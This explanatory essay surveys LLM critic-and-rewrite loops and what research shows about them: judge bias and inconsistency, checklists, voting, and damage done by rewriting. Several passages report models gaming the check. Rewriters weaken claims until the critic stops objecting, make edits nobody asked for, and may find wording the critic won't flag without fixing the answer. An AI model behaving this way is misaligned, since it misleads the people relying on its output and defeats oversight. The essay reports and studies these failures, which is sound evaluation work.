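A critic that writes comments has a threshold too, because it can list only the faults it is sure of or list everything that looks doubtful. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures this by splitting a critique into its smallest separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are true, and recall is the share of the points in an ideal critique that the critique covers. In the paper's data, critiques by LLMs contained 8.1 claims on average, compared with 3.3 in critiques by people, and a rewriter may act on every claim.

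In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

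CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Across the models tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. (The paper's abstract reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's announcement gives the same 63% as a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.)

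McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off after training. They used a search procedure that made the critic quote more passages of the code and comment on each, then picked the critique with the best combination of predicted human rating and number of quoted passages. A larger bonus per passage produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting was best for helping people rate code, which was their purpose. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques and covered about as many real ones, but a critic-and-rewrite loop has no human editor to make these corrections.

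OpenAI later had to choose a setting for a reviewer in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

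Letting the reviewer read the whole code repository and run code helped it find more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate does not measure precision, since a developer may ignore a sound comment or act on an unsound one, nor does it show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a checker used to train a model than from one whose output people read. A critic in a rewrite loop fits neither case. Developers lose patience with false alarms, which isn't a problem with a rewriter, but a rewriter will often act on a bad comment that a developer could dismiss.

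### What critics overlook

*CriticEval*, a benchmark by Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, tested 35 models on nine kinds of task. Human annotators sorted the failures they found in critiques of single answers into six types:

- The critique misses an error.
- It gives no suggestion for repair, or a poor one.
- It treats correct content as an error.
- It contains errors of its own.
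- It is correct but too complex.
- It is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant.

The first two were the most common. The models also wrote their weakest critiques of high-quality answers, because 48% of the errors in those answers were subtle, compared with 9% in low-quality ones. In mathematics and code, answers revised with human feedback passed 43.7% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% with no feedback and 13.0% with the models' own feedback. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap shows how much a rewriter can depend on the critique.

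Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into radiology reports, but undercounted the omissions when more than one true finding was missing. On another set of reports, most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors where experts had marked fewer than six and too few where experts had marked more. The shop's critic might likewise catch "30 days" but fail to notice that a draft never mentions store credit.

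Some faults are visible only across several messages. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, of which the automatic gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all of them, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge was better at catching faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, than those that span several messages, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered.

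The zero, however, was mostly due to how the pipeline recorded and used the judge's findings. The judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had only three headings, intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores; it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few coded checks. Connecting the notes to the gate would not have fully fixed the problem, because it would have stopped 57% of the conversations.

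### Order, length, wording and repetition

Yang, Hou and Yang also found that irrelevant changes swayed all their judges on LLMBar, but swayed the better judges less. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. They measured length bias by padding answers with harmless stock text. It was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

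The order in which texts are presented matters when a critic compares them, as when Lyft's Evaluator chooses among three translations or a critic judges whether a rewrite is better than the draft. A critic that reads a single draft avoids this bias but can still rate padded text too highly. Self-preference, covered in the previous section, is a similar bias.

Yagubyan tested how consistent a judge's verdicts are by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better answer in each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, but on 28% of pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The order of the answers also varied between runs, which probably caused some of the changes. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o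 mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The same judges' scores were unstable too. When they rated single answers from 1 to 10, each rating had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. If the shop's gate requires an 8, a draft that would average 7.7 can pass or fail by chance. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and both judges are small models that newer ones have surpassed, so these rates are probably higher than a current critic would show on clear-cut faults. But a gate's verdict is mainly in doubt on borderline drafts.

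Rewording a critic's prompt can affect its verdicts as much as changing the model. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, the Fanar model missed 14 violations for every false alarm under one prompt and 20 under another. When the prompt included worked examples, the ratio fell to 5. Grok and Gemini also had more misses than false alarms, while ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses. Examples in a prompt can therefore shift a critic's threshold even if the gate stays the same, so a team has to measure misses and false alarms again after every prompt edit.

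### Checklists and coded checks

A general request for criticism leaves the critic to decide what counts as a fault. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) compared such requests with checklists. Seven models wrote short programs that had to call several tools correctly, and a separate program checked the final result. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
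| One attempt, no critique | 62% |
| Free-form critique and rewrite | 64% |
| Running the code and revising from the result | 74% |
| Critique with a fixed checklist | 78% |
| Critique with a checklist written for the task | 86% |

In the best version of the loop, the model first writes a checklist of requirements from the task and the tools' documentation. The critic then marks each item as a pass or a fail and gives reasons, and the checklist stays the same through all rounds. With free-form critique, five of the seven models did worse than with a single attempt. Running the code helped less than using checklists because most of the faulty programs returned the wrong result without an error message.

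The advantage depended on the task and on the documentation. The checklist made little or no difference when most tasks needed only one tool call. When the researchers replaced the parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded 60.0% of the time without the loop and 42.1% with it. The wrong names became requirements in the checklist, and the rewriter changed correct code to meet them.

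When ordinary code can make the check, it gives the same verdict every time. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, rewrites did far less damage when they were based on a program's exact list of failures than when they were based on an LLM's critique. But the code has to test the right thing. When LeVine and colleagues replaced their LLM critic with a program that checked only whether the tool calls had the documented form, the results were worse than with no critique at all. In the shop example, a program that checked only whether every number in the draft appears in the retrieved passages would pass the faulty draft, because "30 days" appears in the passage on unopened items.

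### Several votes

Running the critic three times and following the majority helps if its errors vary randomly between runs. Suppose the shop's critic has a 10% chance of flagging each good draft on any run, and an 80% chance of flagging each faulty one. A majority of three would flag 2.8% of the good drafts and 89.6% of the faulty ones, and the share of rewrites done on good drafts would fall from 70% to 37%. If the critic instead flags the same 95 good drafts on every run, the majority vote will still flag all 95 and use three times as much compute.

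Real critics tend to repeat their errors when they vote more than once. Yang, Hou and Yang had judges vote repeatedly on LLMBar and found that errors across votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, which is consistent with Kohli's results for nine judges.

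Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a verdict more repeatable. In Yagubyan's data, one vote matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and eleven votes 95%. But this measures agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Repeated votes may be most useful for finding drafts on which the critic keeps changing its verdict, which are good candidates for a person to read.

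### Evidence and labelled samples

Requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms in Kumar and colleagues' tests, and it also gives the gate something to check. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) shows why the kind of evidence matters. A judge decided whether texts generated by a medical model revealed a sensitive diagnosis, and a person labelled 300 of the same texts without seeing its verdicts. The judge missed none of the real cases, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false.

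Of the 51 positive verdicts, 18 were based only on symptoms, and just 3 of those were correct. A gate that excluded these 18 would have kept 33 positives, of which 29 were correct. This would have raised precision from 63% to 88% but missed 3 real cases. The gain on new texts could be smaller, because this calculation uses the same sample in which the pattern was found.

The pattern was visible only because a person had labelled a sample. Labels also allow a team to correct its statistics. The shop's critic flags 13.5% of drafts when only 5% are faulty, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that for rare faults, false alarms distort such a rate far more than misses do. The usual correction is

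true fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of good drafts flagged, so the result is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%. The formula is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the team put the false-alarm rate at 12% instead of 10%, the result would be 2.2%. The formula also fails completely for a gate that flags nothing, as Zhang, Wang and Lei note about their own gate. It corrects only the total and doesn't identify which of the flagged drafts are good.

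The sample has to contain enough faulty drafts to estimate the critic's recall. Among 200 random drafts from the shop, about 10 would be faulty, and if the critic caught 8 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Adding drafts that the critic flagged is an easy way to find more faults, but it doesn't show which faults the critic misses, so labellers also have to check some of the drafts it accepted.

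The same labels can be used to set the threshold. The gate checks only whether a score reaches the threshold, so the critic's scores need not be accurate over the whole scale. In LeVine and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B's middle scores predicted success poorly, but 87% of the programs it gave full marks worked, which was reliable enough to use full marks as the signal to stop the loop.

### Reviewers in a team

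Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers on the same tasks, with every agent running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and stay within a cost limit, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

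Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, but none of these reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The experiment measured how agents weighed safety against cost, not how accurate their verdicts were, and the gap was much smaller for some models and on a second task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.

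## How rewriting damages a text

A critic's verdict affects the customer's answer only through the rewriter, which can do harm whether the verdict is right or wrong. Suppose the shop's draft reads, "You can return opened headphones within 30 days for a full refund if you have the order number." The retrieved passages allow returns within 14 days for store credit, and the order number is required. The table shows four ways the rewrite can go wrong.

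| Failure | Critique | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter applies half of a sound critique | The limit is 14 days, and the shop gives store credit. | You can return opened headphones within 14 days for a full refund if you have the order number. |
| The rewriter obeys a wrong complaint | The limit is 14 days, the shop gives store credit, and customers need no order number. | You can return opened headphones within 14 days for store credit. |
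| The rewriter changes something else | The limit is 14 days, and the shop gives store credit. | You can return opened headphones within 14 days for store credit if you have the receipt. |
| The rewriter weakens the claim | The limit is 14 days, and the shop gives store credit. | You may be able to return opened headphones for a limited time if you have the order number. |

The next critique would probably flag the half-applied correction, since the sentence still contradicts the passages. But it could easily miss the problem with the vague version, which doesn't contradict them and only fails to give the customer a deadline.

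### Sound critiques that have little effect

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a good critique five models use. When a model answered a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the right answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter masked the answer if the explanation gave it away. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt.

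Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four tries, then more slowly. It stayed below the level the models would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The content of the feedback mattered. Llama 4 Maverick finished at about 47% on AIME when told only that its answer was wrong, and at 73% when it also received an explanation.

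The model o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten tries. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figure comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it covers just a handful of errors. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options, although they could have found the answer by eliminating each rejected option.

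Raising the temperature helped little. Generating 25 answers, discarding any that repeated an earlier mistake and picking one of the rest at random worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues also examined the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps, but none of these explained the problem. Different models got stuck on different questions.

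Some of what the paper calls resistance may be inability to solve the problem, because the feedback left out the answer and many problems were hard enough that a model could understand the hint and still fail. The shop's rewriter doesn't have to work anything out when the critique is to change 30 days to 14. Madaan and colleagues attributed only 6% of Self-Refine's failures to the rewriter misapplying good feedback. The experiment also can't show whether rewriting damages right answers, because the loop sent only wrong ones back for revision.

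A rewriter that fails to carry out a critique may still change the text, making the failure harder to notice. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) had two models edit the code of diagrams, following instructions such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark. A critic compared each result with the instruction, and the researchers examined 138 of the steps by hand. Many critiques left the diagram no better, mainly because the weaker model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, could not carry them out. Sometimes it reformatted the code, added comments or moved the whole picture. A program that checks only whether the text has changed would count all of these changes as responses to the critique.

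The critiques that led to a perfect diagram located the fault, specified what to change, covered everything that needed fixing and kept to the original instruction. The shop's critic can meet these conditions by quoting the faulty words, giving the replacement and citing the passage.

### Wrong critiques that the rewriter obeys

Reux and colleagues also tried a fake critic that always replied that the model had not applied the change. The Qwen model got only 20 to 24 of 100 diagrams right at first, and it improved about as much with this reply as with its own critiques. Gemini 3 Flash started with about 75 right and got worse. It got the most right, up to 85, when the loop compared each picture with known perfect versions and stopped at a close match. As in the arithmetic of a round, a baseless complaint does more damage when more of the generator's answers are already right.

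Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, traced the damage claim by claim. They wrote 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease, 100 of them built around real patient cases. The loop worked as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote a focused answer of six or seven sentences from memory.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into single claims.
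3. A search retrieved five guideline passages for each claim about the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1 mini judged the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable from those passages.
5. If it had refuted any claims, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix them, and the new version went through the same checks, for up to three rewrites.

The team ran every question three times, which gave 480 first drafts, and put each draft through the loop with four different search set-ups. This produced 1,920 final answers, which are not all independent of one another.

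In the first drafts, the critic refuted 606 claims, including repeats of the same claim across runs and search set-ups. The researchers examined all 606, and a practising internist confirmed the ones they labelled as hallucinations. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the critic was wrong to refute them. A further 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of a guideline.

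Grouping the repeats among the 606 left 160 distinct claims. The table shows what the loop did to 152 of them. The other 8 followed a different edition.

| Outcome | Real hallucinations (59) | Correct claims, wrongly refuted (75) | Claims correct by another source (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 | 3 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 | 0 |
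| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed outcomes across runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The loop repaired 64% of the real hallucinations and turned 20% of the wrongly refuted claims into errors. At those rates, rewriting refuted claims does more good than harm when at least 24% of the refutations are justified, and this critic's share was well above that. The calculation gives every error equal weight and leaves out weakened claims.

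The loops ended with no refuted claim in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search set-up. But this means only that the critic had stopped objecting. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the critic refuted, 27 of which had been correct all along. The other 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to resolve.
- 17 were errors that the corrections had introduced.
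- 3 came from a different edition of a guideline.
- 3 were other new errors.

The corrections therefore caused 35% of these remaining errors. All 49 were in 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7%.

Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold drop in hallucinated content, but that figure compares 284 claims in the first drafts with 32 answers at the end. The number of claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold, which is still a large improvement.

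Both figures leave out errors that the critic accepted. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 450 of 14,274, were wrong. The uncertainty range is wide, from 95 to 963, but even the low end is nearly twice the 49 errors in the final count.

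A second critic could block some of the unjustified complaints before they reach the rewriter. GPT-5.4 judged the same 606 claims from the same passages and also refuted 234 of the 284 hallucinations, but only 113 of the 235 correct claims. If the rewriter had acted only on claims that both models refuted, it would have left 122 more correct claims alone and missed 50 hallucinations. The share of justified complaints would have risen from 47% to 61%. GPT-5.4 had also written the drafts, so a critic less similar to it might catch different errors.

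### Claims weakened until the critic stops objecting

In the cardiology audit, 36 of the 160 distinct claims were weaker after rewriting. Only 8 of the 36 were real hallucinations, where a more cautious claim might be an improvement. The most affected were the 18 claims that were medically sound but had no support in the guidelines the critic could search, and 11 of them came out weaker.

Masimov and colleagues explain that when the critic wrongly refutes a claim, the rewriter must make a correction that the evidence doesn't support. If the critic marks a correct threshold as wrong, the rewriter has no better number to use. It can invent one, keep the old one and have it refuted again, or make the sentence vaguer. The loop favours vagueness because only a refuted claim triggers another rewrite, while a claim too vague to check counts as unverifiable and passes.

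This happened even though the prompt told GPT-5.4 to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge. For rewrites, the prompt also told it to fix only the listed problems and keep everything else. The effect on a reader could be serious. For example, a doctor who asks at what blood pressure to start treatment isn't helped by an answer that treatment depends on blood pressure.

Ordinary code can detect some of this damage. It can report any numbers, dates and names in the draft that are missing from the rewrite, and it can flag a change from "must" to "may". Masimov and colleagues propose a similar check that compares the numbers and the strength of recommendations in each claim with those in its evidence. They estimate that this check would have caught four of the five errors the internist found among accepted claims. In the shop, the critic asked for "30 days" to be removed, but a rewrite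 that gives no number of days should still fail the check.

### Changes that nobody requested

Meaning drift can occur even when the critique is sound and the rewriter follows it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured it in 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert gave each student feedback. Their revisions show what people do with the same critique.

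The researchers gave the original essays and the expert feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In a critic-and-rewrite loop, the expert would be the critic and the model the rewriter. Each model worked under five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

The models changed the essays far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word occurs before and after revision, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

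Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which now made little sense, and deleted the "perhaps".

The expert's feedback covered content as well as wording, so a model told to correct only grammar had partly conflicting instructions. This conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without the feedback.

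### What the distance between embeddings shows

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how far each revision moved an essay's embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced these lists to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, even for minimal and grammar-only edits. The pattern held with other embedding models.

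The shared direction is good evidence that the models pull different essays towards a common kind of text, but weaker evidence that the essays' claims changed. An embedding also reflects style and vocabulary, so replacing a personal anecdote with formal prose can move it a long way without altering the writer's opinion. Conversely, changing 14 days to 30 in the shop's answer would barely move the embedding but would give the customer a false deadline. The reversed comparison in the student's essay shows a changed meaning more clearly than any embedding distance could, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

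For this reason, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a separate scoring program for each type of document instead of using general measures of similarity. The recipe program, for example, compares ingredients, steps and tips. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but lowers the score sharply if 200 g becomes 800 g. General measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

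### Damage over many edits

The scoring programs are part of DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a series of edits. It covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents. Every edit comes with an instruction that undoes it. For example, a model first splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merges the files into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with 19 models. The table gives the average score for four of them, where 100 means an intact document.

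| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

By the end, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the best ones mostly introduced errors into content they kept, which are harder for a reader to notice.

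About 80% of the total damage came from rare, large failures, although the averages look like a slow decline. A model would restore a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's had included at least one such drop. A team that reads ten rewrites and finds no damage may therefore have missed the bad one. However, a program can detect a large loss in a single step more easily than many small ones.

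DELEGATE-52 tests long editing jobs, with no critic and no faults to repair. Its edits reorganise whole documents, so a low score can reflect a failed edit as well as damage elsewhere in the document. Scores also fell much more on longer documents. Between two edits and 20, GPT-5.4 fell from 97.3 to 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, and from 90.1 to 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The results are therefore more relevant to a loop that revises long reports than to one that revises support answers, which are much shorter. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

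Giving the models tools to edit files did not help. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. The models often wrote out whole files even when they could have edited them with code. The researchers note that their tool set-up was basic.

Repeated paraphrase is a simpler test because the model only has to reword a sentence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four small models rephrase sentences from books, film scripts and news 50 times, each time showing the model only its previous output. When the models always chose the most likely next word, most sentences soon settled into a fixed form or a short cycle. When the models chose words with some randomness, they kept producing new versions for much longer.

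In one example, the original sentence was "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B changed "we" to "the story" in its first version, then switched between "the story" and "the narrative". It never returned to "we", and nothing in its input showed that the original had used that word. Geng and colleagues studied variety more than accuracy, so their results don't show how much meaning each step loses. But the example shows why a rewriter should receive the source material and the first draft in every round, as well as the latest version.

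### Measuring what a rewrite preserves

A single quality score can hide damage, because a repaired fault and a new one may cancel out. RARR, an earlier research system that looked up evidence for a text and then revised the text, therefore had separate scores for how well the evidence supported the revision and how much of the original the revision preserved. Reux and colleagues likewise recommend that a critic check for unintended side effects as well as the requested change.

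The shop could measure both by dividing each draft into statements and calculating the fix rate and keep rate for statements instead of whole drafts. It needs both rates because a rewriter that returns every draft unchanged keeps everything but fixes nothing, while one that writes a new answer from the passages may fix every fault but lose details found only in the conversation.

A rewrite has to preserve each correct statement with very high probability. Suppose a draft has one faulty statement and seven correct ones, and each correct statement has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite. If the changes are independent, the chance that all seven survive is 0.98⁷, or about 87%, so about 13% of rewrites damage at least one. In a report with 39 correct statements, about 55% of rewrites would do so. If damage came in rare, large failures, as in DELEGATE-52, it would affect fewer texts but harm each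 of them more.

Another test is to give the system text with no errors and count its edits. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of using a model as a proofreader like this, on Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. The table shows the number of edits per 100 characters, where the ideal is zero.

| Model | One prompt | Language first, then facts | Both together, with search | Agent |
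|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

In a clean paragraph of 466 characters, the benchmark's average length, GLM-4.7 with a single prompt would make about 1.5 unnecessary edits, and DeepSeek's two-stage version would make more than five. The models often justified these edits by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard". Kai and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable standard for when a text needs changing, so they look for something to change when asked to correct one.

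In text that did contain errors, correcting the language first and the facts afterwards also produced more unjustified edits than correcting both together. GLM-4.7's precision was 48.9% with two stages and 62.9% with one. This is partly because each stage is another opportunity to over-correct, and partly because the first stage changes the sentences, which makes it harder for the second to put its corrections in the right place. Strict scoring against one reference may have counted some acceptable edits as mistakes, but both versions were scored this way.

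The shop could run its whole loop on 200 answers that people have approved. Each answer the critic sends to the rewriter is a false alarm, and the rewriter's changes to those answers show how much damage false alarms do. The shop could also give the rewriter approved answers with one harmless request, such as changing the greeting, and count every other change it makes.

### Local edits

The most direct way to limit drift is to let the rewriter change only the faulty part. For each edit, the agents in Kai and colleagues' study had to specify a passage that occurred exactly once in the original, or a program rejected the edit. GLM-4.7 made its fewest unnecessary edits under this rule, but Qwen3-235B made more than it did with a single prompt, so the format alone does not prevent them.

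A local edit also depends on locating the error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their reasoning as separate numbered steps. When an answer was wrong, the model tried to identify the first faulty step, kept everything before the step it chose and continued from there. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if the kept part contained no error. The kept part was error-free in 60% to 80% of cases with separate steps, compared with 30% to 45% with continuous text. These rates are approximate because three other language models marked where the first error was.

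The method regenerates everything after the error. This suits a calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but it would needlessly rewrite the rest of a support answer. The shop could still number the statements in its drafts so that the critic can identify the faulty one.

Very local edits can fail because the rewriter sees too little of the text. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, studied the correction of text-recognition errors in scans of old newspapers and books. In a preliminary test, the system received the exact locations of the errors, taken from the correct text. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in this test. The last column is the percentage of texts that improved minus the percentage that got worse.

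| What the system did | Characters wrong | Improved minus worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Left the text alone | 2.75% | 0 |
| Replaced each faulty part separately | 5.62% | −62 |
| Rewrote the whole text | 2.47% | +42 |
| Rewrote the whole text, then undid edits outside the faulty parts | 2.29% | +65 |
| Rewrote the whole text, then kept only edits outside the faulty parts | 2.92% | −32 |

Having the model replace each faulty part separately doubled the error rate, even though the model was given the location of every error and about 300 characters of context on either side. Of the 3,261 replacements that changed the text, only 331 matched the correct version. In 970 cases the model repeated the faulty words and continued into the text that followed, so that text appeared twice. Rewriting the whole text and then undoing the stray edits worked much better.

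### Undoing edits after the rewrite

The locations of the true errors are unknown in a deployed system, so Fonseca Cacho trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to estimate the chance that an edit is an improvement. A program aligns the rewrite with the original character by character and splits the differences into separate edits. The model scores each edit, and the program restores the original text wherever the chance of improvement is too low, so the result contains only text from the original or the rewrite.

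On new texts, this veto improved the output of all five rewriters in the first test, including two whose edits it had not been trained on. It lowered the share of wrong characters by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points compared with the same rewrites without it. The uncorrected texts had 2.26% wrong characters. After rewriting by Qwen2.5-72B, the share was 1.49% without the veto and 1.06% with it.

However, the veto raised the error rate of the best system in a public competition from 0.50% to 0.65%. Most of that system's edits were right, so most of the edits the veto undid were right too. The gain was also smaller for rewriters with further training on the task. Like a round of critique, a veto helps a rewriter that makes many bad edits but can harm one that makes few. A team therefore has to retest the veto whenever it changes the rewriter.

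A critic-and-rewrite loop could use a simpler rule, because the critic has already marked the faulty parts. The program would compare the rewrite with the draft and undo every edit outside those parts. In the shop's example, this would restore "order number" where the rewriter had put "receipt". In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with an uninformed critic, the rule could have prevented at most 146 of the 331 broken constraints, because the critic had wrongly flagged the other 185.

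The rule would also undo necessary edits if the critic marked too little. If the shop's critic marked only "30 days" and the rewriter also corrected "a full refund" to "store credit", the program would restore "a full refund". The program could instead ask the critic to check any edit outside the marked parts before undoing it. This requires another call, but the critic only has to compare one changed phrase with the passages.

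If the loop ends without an accepted version, the system can return to the first draft. When the models in Samanta and colleagues' study judged their own answers, some loops ran out of attempts before the model accepted one. In those loops, 77% of the initially correct answers ended up wrong, and only 5% of the initially wrong answers ended up correct. Restoring the original answer in these cases, and when the model rejected an answer but could not find a faulty step, turned an overall loss into a small gain. To do this, the pipeline must keep the first draft, and it must still decide whether to release an answer that the critic rejected.

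## Repeated rounds and the decision to stop

In the first round, the shop's critic evaluates the generator's draft reply to the customer. In later rounds, it evaluates text that the rewriter changed so that the critic would no longer flag it. The rewriter can achieve this by correcting the answer or by finding wording that the critic doesn't flag. The stop rule can't distinguish these two cases because it relies on the same critic.

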